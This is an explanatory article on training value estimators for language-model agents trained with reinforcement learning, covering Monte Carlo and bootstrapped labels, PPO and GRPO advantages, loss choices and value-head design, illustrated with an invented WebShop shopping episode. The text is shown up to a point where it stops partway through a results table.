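# Training value estimators for language-model agents on final scores, with penalties for invalid actions

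## How an agent episode is run, scored and predicted

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task by sending commands to an outside system, such as a web browser, a code interpreter or a simulated shop, and receiving the replies. Developers train such agents with reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make outputs that led to high scores more likely. The grader usually gives only one score, after the last command. By then the agent may have sent dozens of commands, some useful, some pointless and some too badly formed for the outside system to run, and the final score alone is not enough to tell which were which. A value estimator is a learned model that predicts, from any point in the attempt, how well the attempt will end. Training algorithms use its predictions to assign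 credit to individual commands.

### One turn

An episode is one attempt at a task, from the task prompt to the last command. It consists of turns, each made up of one model output and the response from the environment, which is the system the agent acts on.

At the start of turn $t$, the model receives the history $h_t$, which consists of the task prompt followed by every earlier output and reply. It then generates an output $a_t$ one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. In many set-ups, the output contains reasoning and a command. *SAPO* (2026), a paper on a training method for agents, describes a common format in which each part sits between its own tags and only the command goes to the environment. A parser, usually a few lines of code, has to find the command and check its form. If it succeeds, the environment runs the command and returns an observation $o_t$, which joins the history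 for the next turn. If it fails, the output is an invalid action, and what happens next depends on the environment.

*A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example from TextWorld, a family of text adventures. The agent outputs "go south" and receives the observation that it now stands in front of a garden. This observation describes only part of the game's state, since the contents of the other rooms stay hidden. Researchers therefore model agent tasks as partially observable Markov decision processes, in which the agent must act on incomplete information. For the same reason, a value estimator takes the whole history as input, not just the latest observation.

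### A six-turn shopping task

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) simulates an online shop with 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written shopping instructions. An agent can only send search[...] with its own query on the search page, and choose[...] with the name of a button on every other page. Choosing the "Buy" button ends the episode.

From here on, the example is an invented episode in a shop of this kind. The agent's instruction is to find waterproof sneakers in black and blue, in a wide fit, for less than 90 dollars.

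| Turn | Command | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | search[waterproof black and blue sneakers] | A page of results |
| 2 | choose[Harbour Trail Shoe (closing bracket missing) | An error message; the results page stays as it was |
| 3 | choose[Harbour Trail Shoe] | The product's page |
| 4 | choose[black and blue] | The same page, colour selected |
| 5 | choose[wide fit] | The same page, fit selected |
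| 6 | choose[Buy] | The episode ends with a final score of 1 |

In WebShop, the final score lies between 0 and 1. It is the share of requirements the purchase meets (requested attributes, requested options and the price limit), multiplied by a factor that drops when the product is the wrong type. The shoe in the example meets all four requirements and scores 1. In the wrong colour, it would have scored 0.75. Yao and colleagues count only a score of 1 as a success.

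The score depends only on what the agent bought. The malformed command at turn 2 did not affect it, and an agent that made the same purchase in five turns with no malformed commands would also have scored 1.

### Return and discount

Reinforcement learning works with rewards, which are numbers attached to turns. The return from turn $t$ is the sum of the rewards from that turn to the end of an episode of $T$ turns:

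$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t} r_T$$

The discount $\gamma$ is at most 1. When it is below 1, a success ten turns away counts for less than a success two turns away, so the agent has a reason to finish quickly. Agent training often uses $\gamma = 1$.

*Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways of assigning rewards. A trainer can give one reward for the outcome at the end, give the sum of the intermediate rewards at the end, or give each intermediate reward at the turn it applies to. If the final score $R$ is the only reward, the return is $G_t = \gamma^{T-t} R$, and with $\gamma = 1$ every turn of an episode has the same return, $R$. An error penalty at turn 2 of the shopping task would be a negative $r_2$. It would count in the returns from turns 1 and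 2 but not in those from later turns, because a return includes only rewards from its own turn onwards.

### What a value is

The return belongs to one episode that actually happened. A value is the average return over all the ways the episode could go on. To state it exactly one needs the notion of a policy, which is the model with its present weights, taken as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible output. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, give the standard definitions for a policy $\pi$ and a single reward at the end:

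$$V^\pi(h) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R \mid h], \qquad Q^\pi(h,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R \mid h, a], \qquad A^\pi(h,a) = Q^\pi(h,a) - V^\pi(h)$$

$V$ is the state value, the expected final score if the policy continues from history $h$. $Q$ is the action value, the expected final score if the next output is $a$ and the policy then continues. The advantage, $A = Q - V$, measures how much better $a$ is than the policy's average output, so it averages to zero over the policy's outputs. Under other reward schemes, the return $G_t$ replaces $R$.

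When the final score is either 0 or 1 and there is no discount, the state value has a simple reading. An expectation is each possible score times its probability, so

$$V^\pi(h) = 1 \cdot P_\pi(R=1 \mid h) + 0 \cdot P_\pi(R=0 \mid h) = P_\pi(R=1 \mid h)$$

and the value is the probability of success. If $V(h) = 0.7$, then an experimenter who could restart the episode from $h$ many times would see about seven attempts in ten succeed. Mukherjee, Carleton and colleagues (2026), in *TREEHCA*, use the same reading for $Q$: it is the probability of success given the history and the next decision, averaged over whatever the environment replies and whatever the policy does later. *Choosing Before Acting* (2026), on agents that compare possible tool calls before making one, defines the worth of a call in this way too, and stresses that it is not a score for the single step.

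The superscript $\pi$ shows that the value of a history depends on the policy. In the shopping task, for example, two policies can give different values to the history that ends with the error message at turn 2. One policy almost always adds the missing bracket, so the malformed command has used up a turn and little else, and the value is about what it was before. Another policy tends to repeat the broken command until it runs out of turns, so the same history has a value close to 0. Training changes the policy, so it also changes what the value estimator should predict. The score of a finished episode does not depend on the policy in this way, and if the agent bought the right shoe, the score is 1 whichever policy made the purchase.

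The expected return can't be read as a probability of success if the task gives partial credit, the return is discounted or errors are penalised. With partial credit, an expected score of 0.75 could mean that the agent is certain to buy an item in the wrong colour, or that it has a 75% chance of making a perfect purchase. Discounting makes the expected return depend on the number of turns left as well as the chance of success, and an error penalty lowers the return even when the task succeeds. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, therefore use an estimator with separate outputs for the expected return and the probability that the agent completes the task.

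### Reward, value, grade and step score

Four things in this field assign a number to a stretch of agent behaviour, and writers do not always distinguish them.

| | What it scores | What the number means | Does the correct number depend on the current policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | A turn, or the episode at its end | An amount that the training algorithm adds into the return | No |
| Value estimator | Any history, finished or not | The return to expect from here | Yes |
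| Outcome reward model | A finished episode | The probability that the result is correct | No |
| Process reward model | A single step or turn | The quality of that step | Not if the labels mark correctness |

The reward is part of the task definition, and it often comes from a program that compares the purchase with the instruction or runs the tests, rather than from a learned model. The other three are learned models and are hard to tell apart by architecture. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an outcome reward model and a value function can both output one number per token through the same kind of output layer. They differ in where their labels come from. An outcome reward model learns from a fixed collection of attempts already marked right or wrong, whereas a value function normally learns from fresh attempts by the current policy, and its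 targets change as the policy does.

The distinction is less sharp than the table suggests. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) examines a model that learns only from final correctness and then scores partial solutions. With no discount and no intermediate rewards, such a model is in effect a value model, because the best it can do with a partial solution is predict how the finished one will turn out. However, its predictions apply to the policy that wrote the training solutions, so they become outdated if training has since changed the policy, unlike a grade for a finished answer.

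A process reward model scores the result of a step, while a value estimator predicts the return that will follow. *Reasoning Language Models* (2025), a survey of reasoning systems, illustrates the difference with the equation $x^2 + y^2 = 1$. Suppose the next step is to substitute $y = \sqrt{1 - x^2}$. A process reward model scores the quality of the position that this step produces, whether or not a correct solution follows. The state value at the start is the average return over all the solutions that might follow from there, and the action value of the substitution is the expected return after making it. At turn 2 of the shopping task, a process reward model that marks correct steps should give the malformed command a low score, while the prediction of a value estimator trained on a policy that recovers easily should hardly change.

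Some step labels are also value estimates, because developers produce them by running several continuations from the step and counting how many succeed. The textbook still calls a model trained on these labels a process reward model, as long as the labels apply to steps. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the whole field, notes that process reward models are related to value functions and are typically harder to learn than outcome reward models. A later section covers their failures.

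### Advantages with and without a value estimator

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, is the standard algorithm that uses a value estimator. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced it for simulated robots and video games. PPO alternates between two stages: it collects episodes with the current policy, then makes several passes over them to update the weights. For each step it compares what the estimator $\hat V$ predicted before with what it predicted after, plus any reward in between:

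$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat V(h_{t+1}) - \hat V(h_t)$$

The estimated advantage is a weighted sum of these differences, $\delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$, where $\lambda$ is a setting between 0 and 1. This formula is called generalized advantage estimation. When $\lambda$ is 0, the advantage is the change in prediction over one step, which has little noise but includes every error the estimator makes. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that when $\lambda$ is 1, with no discount and only a final score, the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is $R - \hat V(h_t)$, the actual result minus the predicted one. PPO then makes outputs more likely if their advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any probability by more than a set proportion, such as 20%, in one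 round. The value estimator is trained alongside the policy, usually by minimising the squared gap between its predictions and the returns.

A step in these formulas can be a token or a whole turn. Most implementations for agents use tokens, which *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) traces to single-answer tasks. *Turn-PPO* instead computes one advantage per turn. Ren and colleagues offer some support for using turns. In 2,048 episodes from one search agent, differences between turns accounted for a median of 89.5% of the variation in the estimator's predictions within an episode. This is a single training run, but it is plausible that most of the variation lies between turns, because the environment doesn't change while the model is generating an output.

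Group-relative training does without the estimator. Its best-known form is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. The paper gives two reasons for dropping the value model. It is typically about as large as the policy itself, so it costs a great deal of memory and computation, and a reward that arrives only at the last token makes it hard to train a model that is accurate at every token. GRPO instead samples a group of attempts at the same task and uses their average score as the baseline:

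$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

If one attempt in four succeeds, GRPO gives every token of that attempt an advantage of about +1.7 and every token of the failed attempts about −0.6. If the other attempts in the shopping episode's group included failures, GRPO would therefore reinforce the malformed command at turn 2 as strongly as the purchase at turn 6. PPO also gives the malformed command a positive advantage when $\lambda = 1$ and the prediction before turn 2 is below 1, though this advantage is smaller than turn 3's if the estimator's prediction fell after the error.

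Using a group has two further drawbacks. When all its attempts end with the same score, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal, as *Divergent Paths* (2026) points out for agent tasks. The update must also wait for the slowest attempt. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this delay as a problem for systems that generate attempts and update weights at the same time, because the policy that produced the waiting attempts becomes increasingly out of date.

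Direct comparisons of GRPO and PPO on agent tasks disagree. Li and colleagues found that GRPO training often collapsed abruptly on WebShop and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, while PPO was steadier. In Liu and colleagues' baselines for a model of 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO did better, completing 56.8% of WebShop tasks against 51.5% for PPO, and 72.8% against 54.4% in the simulated household ALFWorld. How much the value estimator has learned may explain part of the disagreement. *Li2SAO* (2026) compares GRPO with a method that makes one attempt per task and relies on a value estimator that is not trained in advance. GRPO did better on single-turn reasoning. The estimator-based method did better on multi-turn agent tasks, but only after a slow start, when its estimator could not yet predict much.

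## Turning one final score into a label for every turn

A value estimator learns from examples that pair a history with the number it should predict for it. The shopping episode has six histories, one before each command, but only one score. The trainer has to compute six labels from that score, and the formula determines what the estimator learns to predict.

### Labels from the observed return

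The most direct label for a turn is the return that followed it, which is $G_t = \gamma^{T-t} R$ when the final score $R$ is the only reward. This label is a Monte Carlo target. For the shopping episode, with $T = 6$, $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, the label is $0.95^5 = 0.774$ at turn 1, 0.815 at turn 2, 0.857 at turn 3, 0.903 at turn 4, 0.95 at turn 5 and 1 at turn 6. With $\gamma = 1$, all six labels are 1. A purchase in the wrong colour would multiply every label by 0.75.

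The estimator can't reproduce such labels exactly, because similar histories lead to different scores. Under squared error it does best by predicting their average. For a given history $h$, the expected error $\mathbb{E}[(v - G)^2 \mid h]$ has the slope $2(v - \mathbb{E}[G \mid h])$, which is zero when $v = \mathbb{E}[G \mid h]$. With $\gamma = 1$ and a 0-or-1 score, that average is the probability of success. With a smaller $\gamma$ it is a product:

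$$\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{T-t} R \mid h_t] = P(R = 1 \mid h_t) \cdot \mathbb{E}[\gamma^{T-t} \mid h_t, R = 1]$$

A prediction of 0.774 could then mean that success is certain but five turns away, or that the next command has a 77.4% chance of completing the task.

The discount also lowers the labels of turns that come before a wasted one. Without the malformed command, the episode would have taken five turns and the label at turn 1 would have been 0.815, so the error lowers that label by about 0.04 even if the trainer sets no penalty for it. On long tasks, the same discount brings the labels of early turns close to zero. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* allows its coding agent up to 300 turns. If such an agent succeeds at turn 300, the label at turn 1 is about 0.0000002 with $\gamma = 0.95$ and about 0.05 with $\gamma = 0.99$.

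No single episode shows which turn mattered. With $\gamma = 1$, the histories before and after the malformed command both have the label 1, so the estimator can't learn that such errors do harm unless other episodes containing them fail more often. Identical labels do make it practical to train on every token of a finished solution in parallel. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) do this with written solutions to maths problems. They train a small network to predict success from the language model's internal activations, and abandon a solution when the prediction falls too low. On competition problems where the model Phi-3 alone solved 16%, they set a threshold that abandoned 90% of attempts, and 64% of the remaining attempts were correct, compared with 34% for the best alternative method. One repeated label per solution was therefore enough to train a useful predictor,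 at least for maths.

### Labels from the next prediction

A trainer can also build a label from what the estimator predicts one turn later. The return has a recursive form, $G_t = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$, and averaging both sides over everything that might happen gives

$$V(h_t) = \mathbb{E}[r_t + \gamma V(h_{t+1}) \mid h_t]$$

The true $V$ is unknown, so the trainer substitutes the current estimate $\hat V$. The result is the one-step bootstrapped target, $y_t = r_t + \gamma \hat V(h_{t+1})$. Learning from targets of this kind goes by the name of temporal difference learning. With zero reward before the end, the target becomes

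$$y_t = \gamma \hat V(h_{t+1}) \ \text{ for } t < T, \qquad y_T = R$$

The observed score enters only the last label. Suppose a six-turn episode scores 1, a new estimator predicts 0.5 for every history, and $\gamma = 1$. The labels for turns 1 to 5 already match the predictions of 0.5, so the first training pass corrects only turn 6. The label for turn 5 becomes 1 on the second pass, the label for turn 4 on the third, and the score reaches turn 1 on the sixth. This count assumes that every pass fits its labels exactly. A neural network spreads each correction over similar histories, so the process is less orderly, but the starting problem is the same. With $\gamma = 1$, any estimator that predicts the same number for all histories already fits every label before the last turn.

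*Are Value Functions Generalizable?*, a blog post about training a web agent on live sites, gives this as its reason for using Monte Carlo targets: with bootstrapped ones, the critic would chase its own predictions. (The post writes the exponent as $T-1-t$, which is the same formula with turns numbered from 0.)

Between the two kinds of label lies a weighted mixture, with a setting $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

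$$y_t^\lambda = r_t + \gamma\left[(1-\lambda)\hat V(h_{t+1}) + \lambda\, y_{t+1}^\lambda\right], \qquad y_T^\lambda = R$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the one-step target and $\lambda = 1$ gives the Monte Carlo target. The mixture equals the current prediction $\hat V(h_t)$ plus the advantage from generalized advantage estimation with the same $\lambda$. With $\gamma = 1$ and no reward before the end, it expands to

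$$y_t^\lambda = (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=t+1}^{T} \lambda^{k-t-1}\, \hat V(h_k) + \lambda^{T-t} R$$

The table gives the labels for the shopping episode. The two right-hand columns assume an estimator that predicts 0.5 everywhere.

| Turn | Monte Carlo, γ = 0.95 | Monte Carlo, γ = 1 | One-step, γ = 1 | λ = 0.95, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.774 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.887 |
| 2 | 0.815 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.907 |
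| 3 | 0.857 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.929 |
| 4 | 0.903 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.951 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.975 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Setting $\gamma$ or $\lambda$ below 1 reduces the weight of the final score in early labels. Lowering $\gamma$ pulls those labels towards 0, whereas lowering $\lambda$ pulls them towards the estimator's predictions at later turns, which is harmless if those predictions are right.

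### Bias against noise

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the standard argument for bootstrapping, which goes back to a 1988 paper by Richard Sutton. Monte Carlo returns are correct on average but noisy, because they add up random rewards over the whole episode. A one-step target depends on one reward and one transition, so it has little noise, but it is biased while the next prediction is wrong. On a random walk with five states, Sutton's method learned faster than Monte Carlo and used less data.

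When an agent task has only one final score, the noise in a Monte Carlo label comes entirely from whether the attempt happened to succeed, and it can be large. Suppose that the chance of success before the first search is 0.7, and that the results page changes it to 0.8 or 0.6 with equal probability. The Monte Carlo label is 1 or 0, with a variance of $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$. A one-step label from a perfect estimator is 0.8 or 0.6, with a variance of 0.01. Matching the precision of one such label would require averaging 21 observed outcomes.

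However, training is supposed to produce a perfect estimator, so it can't start with one. If the estimator predicts 0.5 for both results pages, the one-step label is always 0.5. That label has no noise, but it is 0.2 too low, and it stays too low until the estimator's predictions for those pages are corrected, however many episodes the trainer collects. The noise in Monte Carlo labels averages out over many episodes, but more slowly than it would if the labels were independent. All the labels in an episode share one outcome, so an episode of 300 turns yields 300 labels but only one success or failure.

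Robotics offers some evidence for bootstrapping. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) trained a success predictor with each kind of label on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and the bootstrapped version scored substantially better on two measures of temporal consistency. The paper argues that when the later predictions are already correct, a bootstrapped target has the same expectation as the final outcome and a lower variance. But bootstrapping trains neighbouring predictions to agree, so measures of consistency favour it, and the better scores don't show that the predicted probabilities were closer to the true ones.

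The more predictions lie between a label and the final score, the less weight the score has in that label. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the score has a weight of 0.774 in the first of six turn labels. If the steps are tokens instead, *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) calculates that the weight falls to about 0.006 after a hundred steps. A single reasoning passage can be longer than a hundred tokens, so a $\lambda$ that suits turns can leave the score with almost no weight in nearly all of a token-level estimator's labels.

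### Separate λ values for the estimator and the policy

PPO uses $\lambda$ in two places, in the labels for the estimator and in the advantages for the policy. Implementations commonly set both to 0.95, a value inherited from work on simulated robots and video games. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) propose VC-PPO, which uses $\lambda = 1$ for the estimator, making its labels pure Monte Carlo targets, and a lower value for the policy. They argue that the estimator can tolerate noisy labels because regression averages them, whereas noise in the advantages goes straight into the policy's updates.

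They tested the policy's setting on problems from a US mathematics competition, the AIME, with a model of 32 billion parameters and the estimator's $\lambda$ fixed at 1:

| λ for the policy | AIME problems solved |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
| 1.0 | 29.4% |

These results support a policy value slightly below 1. The evidence for the estimator's value is less clear. When Yuan and colleagues removed the separation, the score fell from 41.9% to 29.4%, but the run with both values at 1 also scored 29.4%, so the ablation may measure the harm of noisy policy updates rather than that of bootstrapped labels. Plain PPO with both values at 0.95 reached only 5.6%, but it also lacked VC-PPO's pretraining of the estimator.

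*VAPO*, which builds on the same method, provides a more direct test. Its full system scored 60 on the AIME, but only 33 without separate values. The paper attributes the drop to the score fading from the estimator's labels over long answers. Both papers studied single long answers to maths problems, with no environment to add noise.

Yuan and colleagues also argue from a derivation that an estimator trained with its own $\lambda$ adds no further bias to the policy's update. The derivation removes the prediction that PPO subtracts as a baseline, and this baseline causes no bias. But the predictions at later steps remain in the formula whenever the policy's $\lambda$ is below 1, so a poor estimator still biases the update.

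*VAPO* makes the policy's $\lambda$ depend on the output's length $l$, with $\lambda = 1 - 1/(\alpha l)$. The sum of the weights is then about $\alpha l$, which is proportional to the output's length. Without this rule, the score fell from 60 to 45. For any long output, the weight of the final result at the first token is about $e^{-1/\alpha}$. With *VAPO*'s $\alpha = 0.05$, this is about two in a billion, so the training signal for the first tokens comes almost entirely from the estimator. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* uses the same rule for agents but sets $\alpha = 1.5$, which gives a weight of about one half.

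That system also trains its estimator with $\lambda = 1$, and its developers used it in training GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. The web agent in *Are Value Functions Generalizable?* uses opposite extremes for the estimator and the policy. Its estimator trains on Monte Carlo labels ($\lambda = 1$), and its policy trains on the change in prediction from one turn to the next ($\lambda = 0$). Both sources use Monte Carlo labels for agents, but neither isolates the effect of the estimator's $\lambda$.

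### Squared error and cross-entropy

The loss function measures how far a prediction $v$ lies from its label $y$. The usual choices are squared error, $(v-y)^2$, and binary cross-entropy, $-y \log v - (1-y)\log(1-v)$. For a 0-or-1 score with success probability $p$, the expected cross-entropy has slope $-p/v + (1-p)/(1-v)$, which is zero at $v = p$, the same prediction that minimizes expected squared error. Davidov and colleagues prove that cross-entropy recovers the success probability if the network can represent it, and prove a matching result for squared error with continuous scores.

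Cross-entropy corrects confident mistakes much more strongly than squared error does when the estimator's last layer is a sigmoid, a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The slope with respect to the sigmoid's input is $v - y$ for cross-entropy and $2(v-y)\,v(1-v)$ for squared error. If the estimator predicts 0.01 for an attempt that succeeds, the slopes are −0.99 and about −0.02, roughly a fiftyfold difference. Using squared error without a sigmoid avoids the weak slope, but the estimator can then predict values below 0 or above 1.

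Cross-entropy also works with discounted labels such as 0.774, since the expected loss depends only on the average label. It fails for labels below 0, which error penalties can produce, because the loss then has no minimum. The estimator can instead predict a distribution over several fixed values. *Learning What to Investigate Next* (2026), on research agents, splits each Monte Carlo return between the two nearest values so that their weighted average equals the return. With values at 0.75 and 1, for example, a label of 0.774 becomes a weight of 0.904 on 0.75 and 0.096 on 1. The method uses the language model's probabilities for a set of label tokens, so the estimator needs no new output layer.

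Evidence from other areas of reinforcement learning mostly favours cross-entropy over squared error. *Stop Regressing* (2024) found that cross-entropy clearly beat squared error on Atari games when each label was spread over several neighbouring values. Splitting the label between only two values, as the research agent does, performed worse than squared error, though it was more stable in long training on fixed data. *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2025) offers a theoretical reason for cross-entropy's better results. The average absolute error of the predictions bounds a policy's shortfall from the best policy better than the average squared error does, and cross-entropy is more closely aligned with absolute error. The paper's theory and its experiments with linear models concern methods that choose actions directly from predicted values,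 whereas PPO uses the predictions only to compute advantages.

Neither loss guarantees reliable probabilities in practice. Davidov and colleagues trained with cross-entropy and still had to recalibrate the predictions before treating them as probabilities of success.

### Two uses of the discounted score

OpenHands is an open-source software agent. Wang (2025), in *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model*, describes a critic for choosing among its attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues. The developers fine-tuned a coding model with 32 billion parameters and added a regression head, an output layer that produces one number. Unit tests give the final reward $r_T$, which is 1 if all of them pass and 0 otherwise. The other labels follow from the rule

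$$r_t = \gamma\, r_{t+1}, \qquad \gamma = 0.99$$

Wang calls this a temporal difference objective. Applying the rule repeatedly gives $r_t = \gamma^2 r_{t+2} = \dots = \gamma^{T-t} r_T$, which is the discounted Monte Carlo target. A temporal difference target usually includes the critic's prediction $\hat V(h_{t+1})$, but this one does not. Training on it therefore avoids the bias of bootstrapping, but provides no separate evidence about which actions contributed to the outcome. In a successful attempt of 100 turns, the label rises from 0.37 to 1 regardless of what the agent did at each turn.

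OpenHands solved 60.6% of the benchmark with one attempt per issue, and 66.4% when the critic chose among five attempts. Wang reports that the trained critic worked better than prompting an existing model to choose. These results are good evidence that the critic can rank finished attempts, but only weak evidence about its predictions partway through an attempt. The label at the last turn is the undiscounted test result, so a model trained only on finished attempts might have ranked them just as well.

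Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025), a search agent that takes 23 steps per task on average, uses the same formula to favour short solutions rather than to train a value estimator. Its training algorithm, REINFORCE, scales the update for each output by a reward, and the reward for step $i$ of a correct episode is $r \times \gamma^{T-i}$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, for example, the first step would earn 0.54 in a correct episode of 13 steps and 0.32 in one of 23, while the last step would earn 1 in both.

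Moonshot AI applies the decay only to correct episodes. This matters if failures score below 0, as in Yuan and colleagues' experiments, where a wrong answer scores −1. Decay would shrink that penalty to −0.54 at the first step of a 13-step failure and to −0.32 at the first step of a 23-step one, which would favour longer failures.

### Several outcomes from one checkpoint

If the environment can save and restore its state, a trainer can reduce the noise of a Monte Carlo label without bootstrapping by restarting the episode from a saved turn several times and averaging the scores. Suppose the trainer restores the shopping episode just after the error message and runs four continuations. Three buy the right shoe, and one repeats the broken command until it runs out of turns. The label for that history is 0.75, whereas the original episode alone gave 1. Averaging $M$ continuations divides the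 variance by $M$, so four continuations halve the typical error.

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Much, Then Where*, train an estimator this way in three simulated environments: WebShop, the household ALFWorld and the science laboratory ScienceWorld. They restore up to two checkpoints per episode, one from each half, and run four continuations from each with the policy's weights frozen. They use the average score of those continuations only as a label for the estimator, which they train with squared error. Replacing the estimator-based credit with equal credit for every action lowered the success rate by 2.1 percentage points on ALFWorld, 1.9 on WebShop and 3.5 on ScienceWorld.

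The method needed 3.5 times as many interactions with the environment as the baseline and 1.25 times as much running time. Larger budgets brought little more:

| Checkpoints × continuations | Interactions | Running time | Gain in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 1.4× | 1.06× | 1.3 points |
| 2 × 2 | 2.5× | 1.15× | 2.4 points |
| 2 × 4 | 3.5× | 1.25× | 2.9 points |
| 4 × 4 | 5.8× | 1.43× | 3.1 points |

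In a second sweep in the paper's appendix, the largest budget scores slightly below the 2 × 4 setting. The labels can also be biased because each continuation stops after 15 more turns. Episodes in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld can last 50 turns, so a checkpoint early in a slow but successful attempt can receive a label that is too low.

Running time depends heavily on the model and the environment. *ProAct* (2026) measured 3 to 6 seconds per step for a model with 4 billion parameters. At that speed, producing a single label from four continuations of ten steps each, run one after another, would take two to four minutes. *ProAct* instead uses a random policy to play out the continuations. This is fast, but it estimates how well a random player would do from that position, which can differ greatly from how well the agent would do. Live websites pose a more basic problem, because a trainer cannot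 return a real shop to its state ten minutes earlier.

*FOCUS* (Jiang, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) aims to run continuations where they help most. It favours histories where the estimator's predictions disagree with the observed outcomes or where the outcomes are mixed, and gives less priority to those that already have many continuations. Because of this selective sampling, the finished attempts below a checkpoint no longer represent what the policy would do, so the method averages one step of the tree at a time instead of averaging their final scores directly. At each later checkpoint, it uses a blend of the estimator's prediction and the sampled evidence. With four continuations averaging 0.75 and a prediction of 0.5, the blend is $(0.5 + 4 \times 0.75)/5 = 0.7$. Labels for earlier checkpoints are therefore partly bootstrapped, but from predictions corrected by new outcomes.

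On DeonticBench, a test of applying statutes to cases, a 9-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 56.5% of held-out questions correctly. With randomly placed continuations, the same method reached 52.7%, barely above the 52.4% reached by GRPO, which uses no estimator. An existing rule that favours checkpoints with uncertain outcomes reached 55.9%, so most of the gain came from avoiding random placement and little from the exact formula for choosing checkpoints.

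## Building the estimator and the ways its training goes wrong

A value estimator must take in a history of thousands of tokens and return one number. Developers usually make one from a language model, often the same model the agent started from. How they convert it affects what the estimator predicts, how much compute it uses and how its training can fail.

### Turning a language model into an estimator

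A language model represents each token of its input as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers known as Transformer blocks. An output layer then converts the final vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. To make an estimator, the developer replaces this output layer with a value head, which computes a single number:

$$\hat V(h) = w^\top x + b$$

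Here $x$ is the final vector at one chosen position, and $w$ and $b$ are new weights trained from scratch. The other layers keep what they learned from text.

The web agent in *Are Value Functions Generalizable?* has an estimator of this kind, a full copy of the base model with a value head. Its training method, ArCHer-PPO, simplifies ArCHer, a two-level method from 2024 that learns values for whole turns and uses them to train a policy that writes tokens. ArCHer-PPO keeps the turn values but drops the two-level structure. It takes the value head's prediction once per turn, at the last token of the observation, just before the agent's output begins. Because the vector at each position in this type of language model depends only on that token and earlier ones, the prediction can depend on the whole observation but not on what the agent is about to write.

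At turn 3 of the shopping task, the trainer should read the value head just before the command choose[Harbour Trail Shoe]. If it read the head at the end of the command instead, the estimator would learn the action value $Q$. With $\lambda = 1$, the advantage would then be $R - Q(h,a)$, which averages to zero for every command, good or bad, so the policy would have nothing to learn from.

A full copy of the model takes a lot of memory, which developers can reduce in several ways. Davidov and colleagues' small network, which predicts success from the language model's activations, is among the options that need the least memory, but its inputs change whenever training updates the policy. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps one frozen base model and gives the policy and the estimator separate adapters, small sets of trainable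 weights added to the base model. The two then share most of their weights, but training one does not disturb the other.

*VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts the estimator from the same checkpoint as the policy but keeps only the first two of 28 blocks, and trains both. This cut the estimator's median time per training step from 152 to 20 seconds on ALFWorld and from 92 to 8 seconds on WebShop, or from over a quarter of the whole step to about 4%. Agents trained with a two-block estimator also succeeded more often than those trained with eight or 28 blocks. These results weaken *DeepSeekMath*'s argument that value models require too much computation. The higher success rates may be partly due to the small amount of data, since 150 updates with 128 episodes each provide only 19,200 final scores, and a shallow network may fit so few outcomes more easily. Both environments are also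 small simulations, so the results don't show whether two blocks could judge a long debugging session.

### One value per turn or one per token

A turn-level estimator makes six predictions in the shopping episode. A token-level one makes perhaps several hundred, one before each token the agent generates, and skips tokens from the environment. Both take the same computation because the network processes the whole transcript either way.

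Li and colleagues, who proposed Turn-PPO, argue that token-level values are harder to learn in multi-turn tasks. Within an output, the history grows by one token per step. Between two outputs it grows by a whole web page. They expect an estimator that has to cover both kinds of step to drift towards an average value. Turn-PPO reads one value at the end of each observation, like ArCHer-PPO, and earned higher average rewards than token-level PPO in all five comparisons:

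| Task | Model | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, no reasoning | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, with reasoning | 0.54 | 0.55 |
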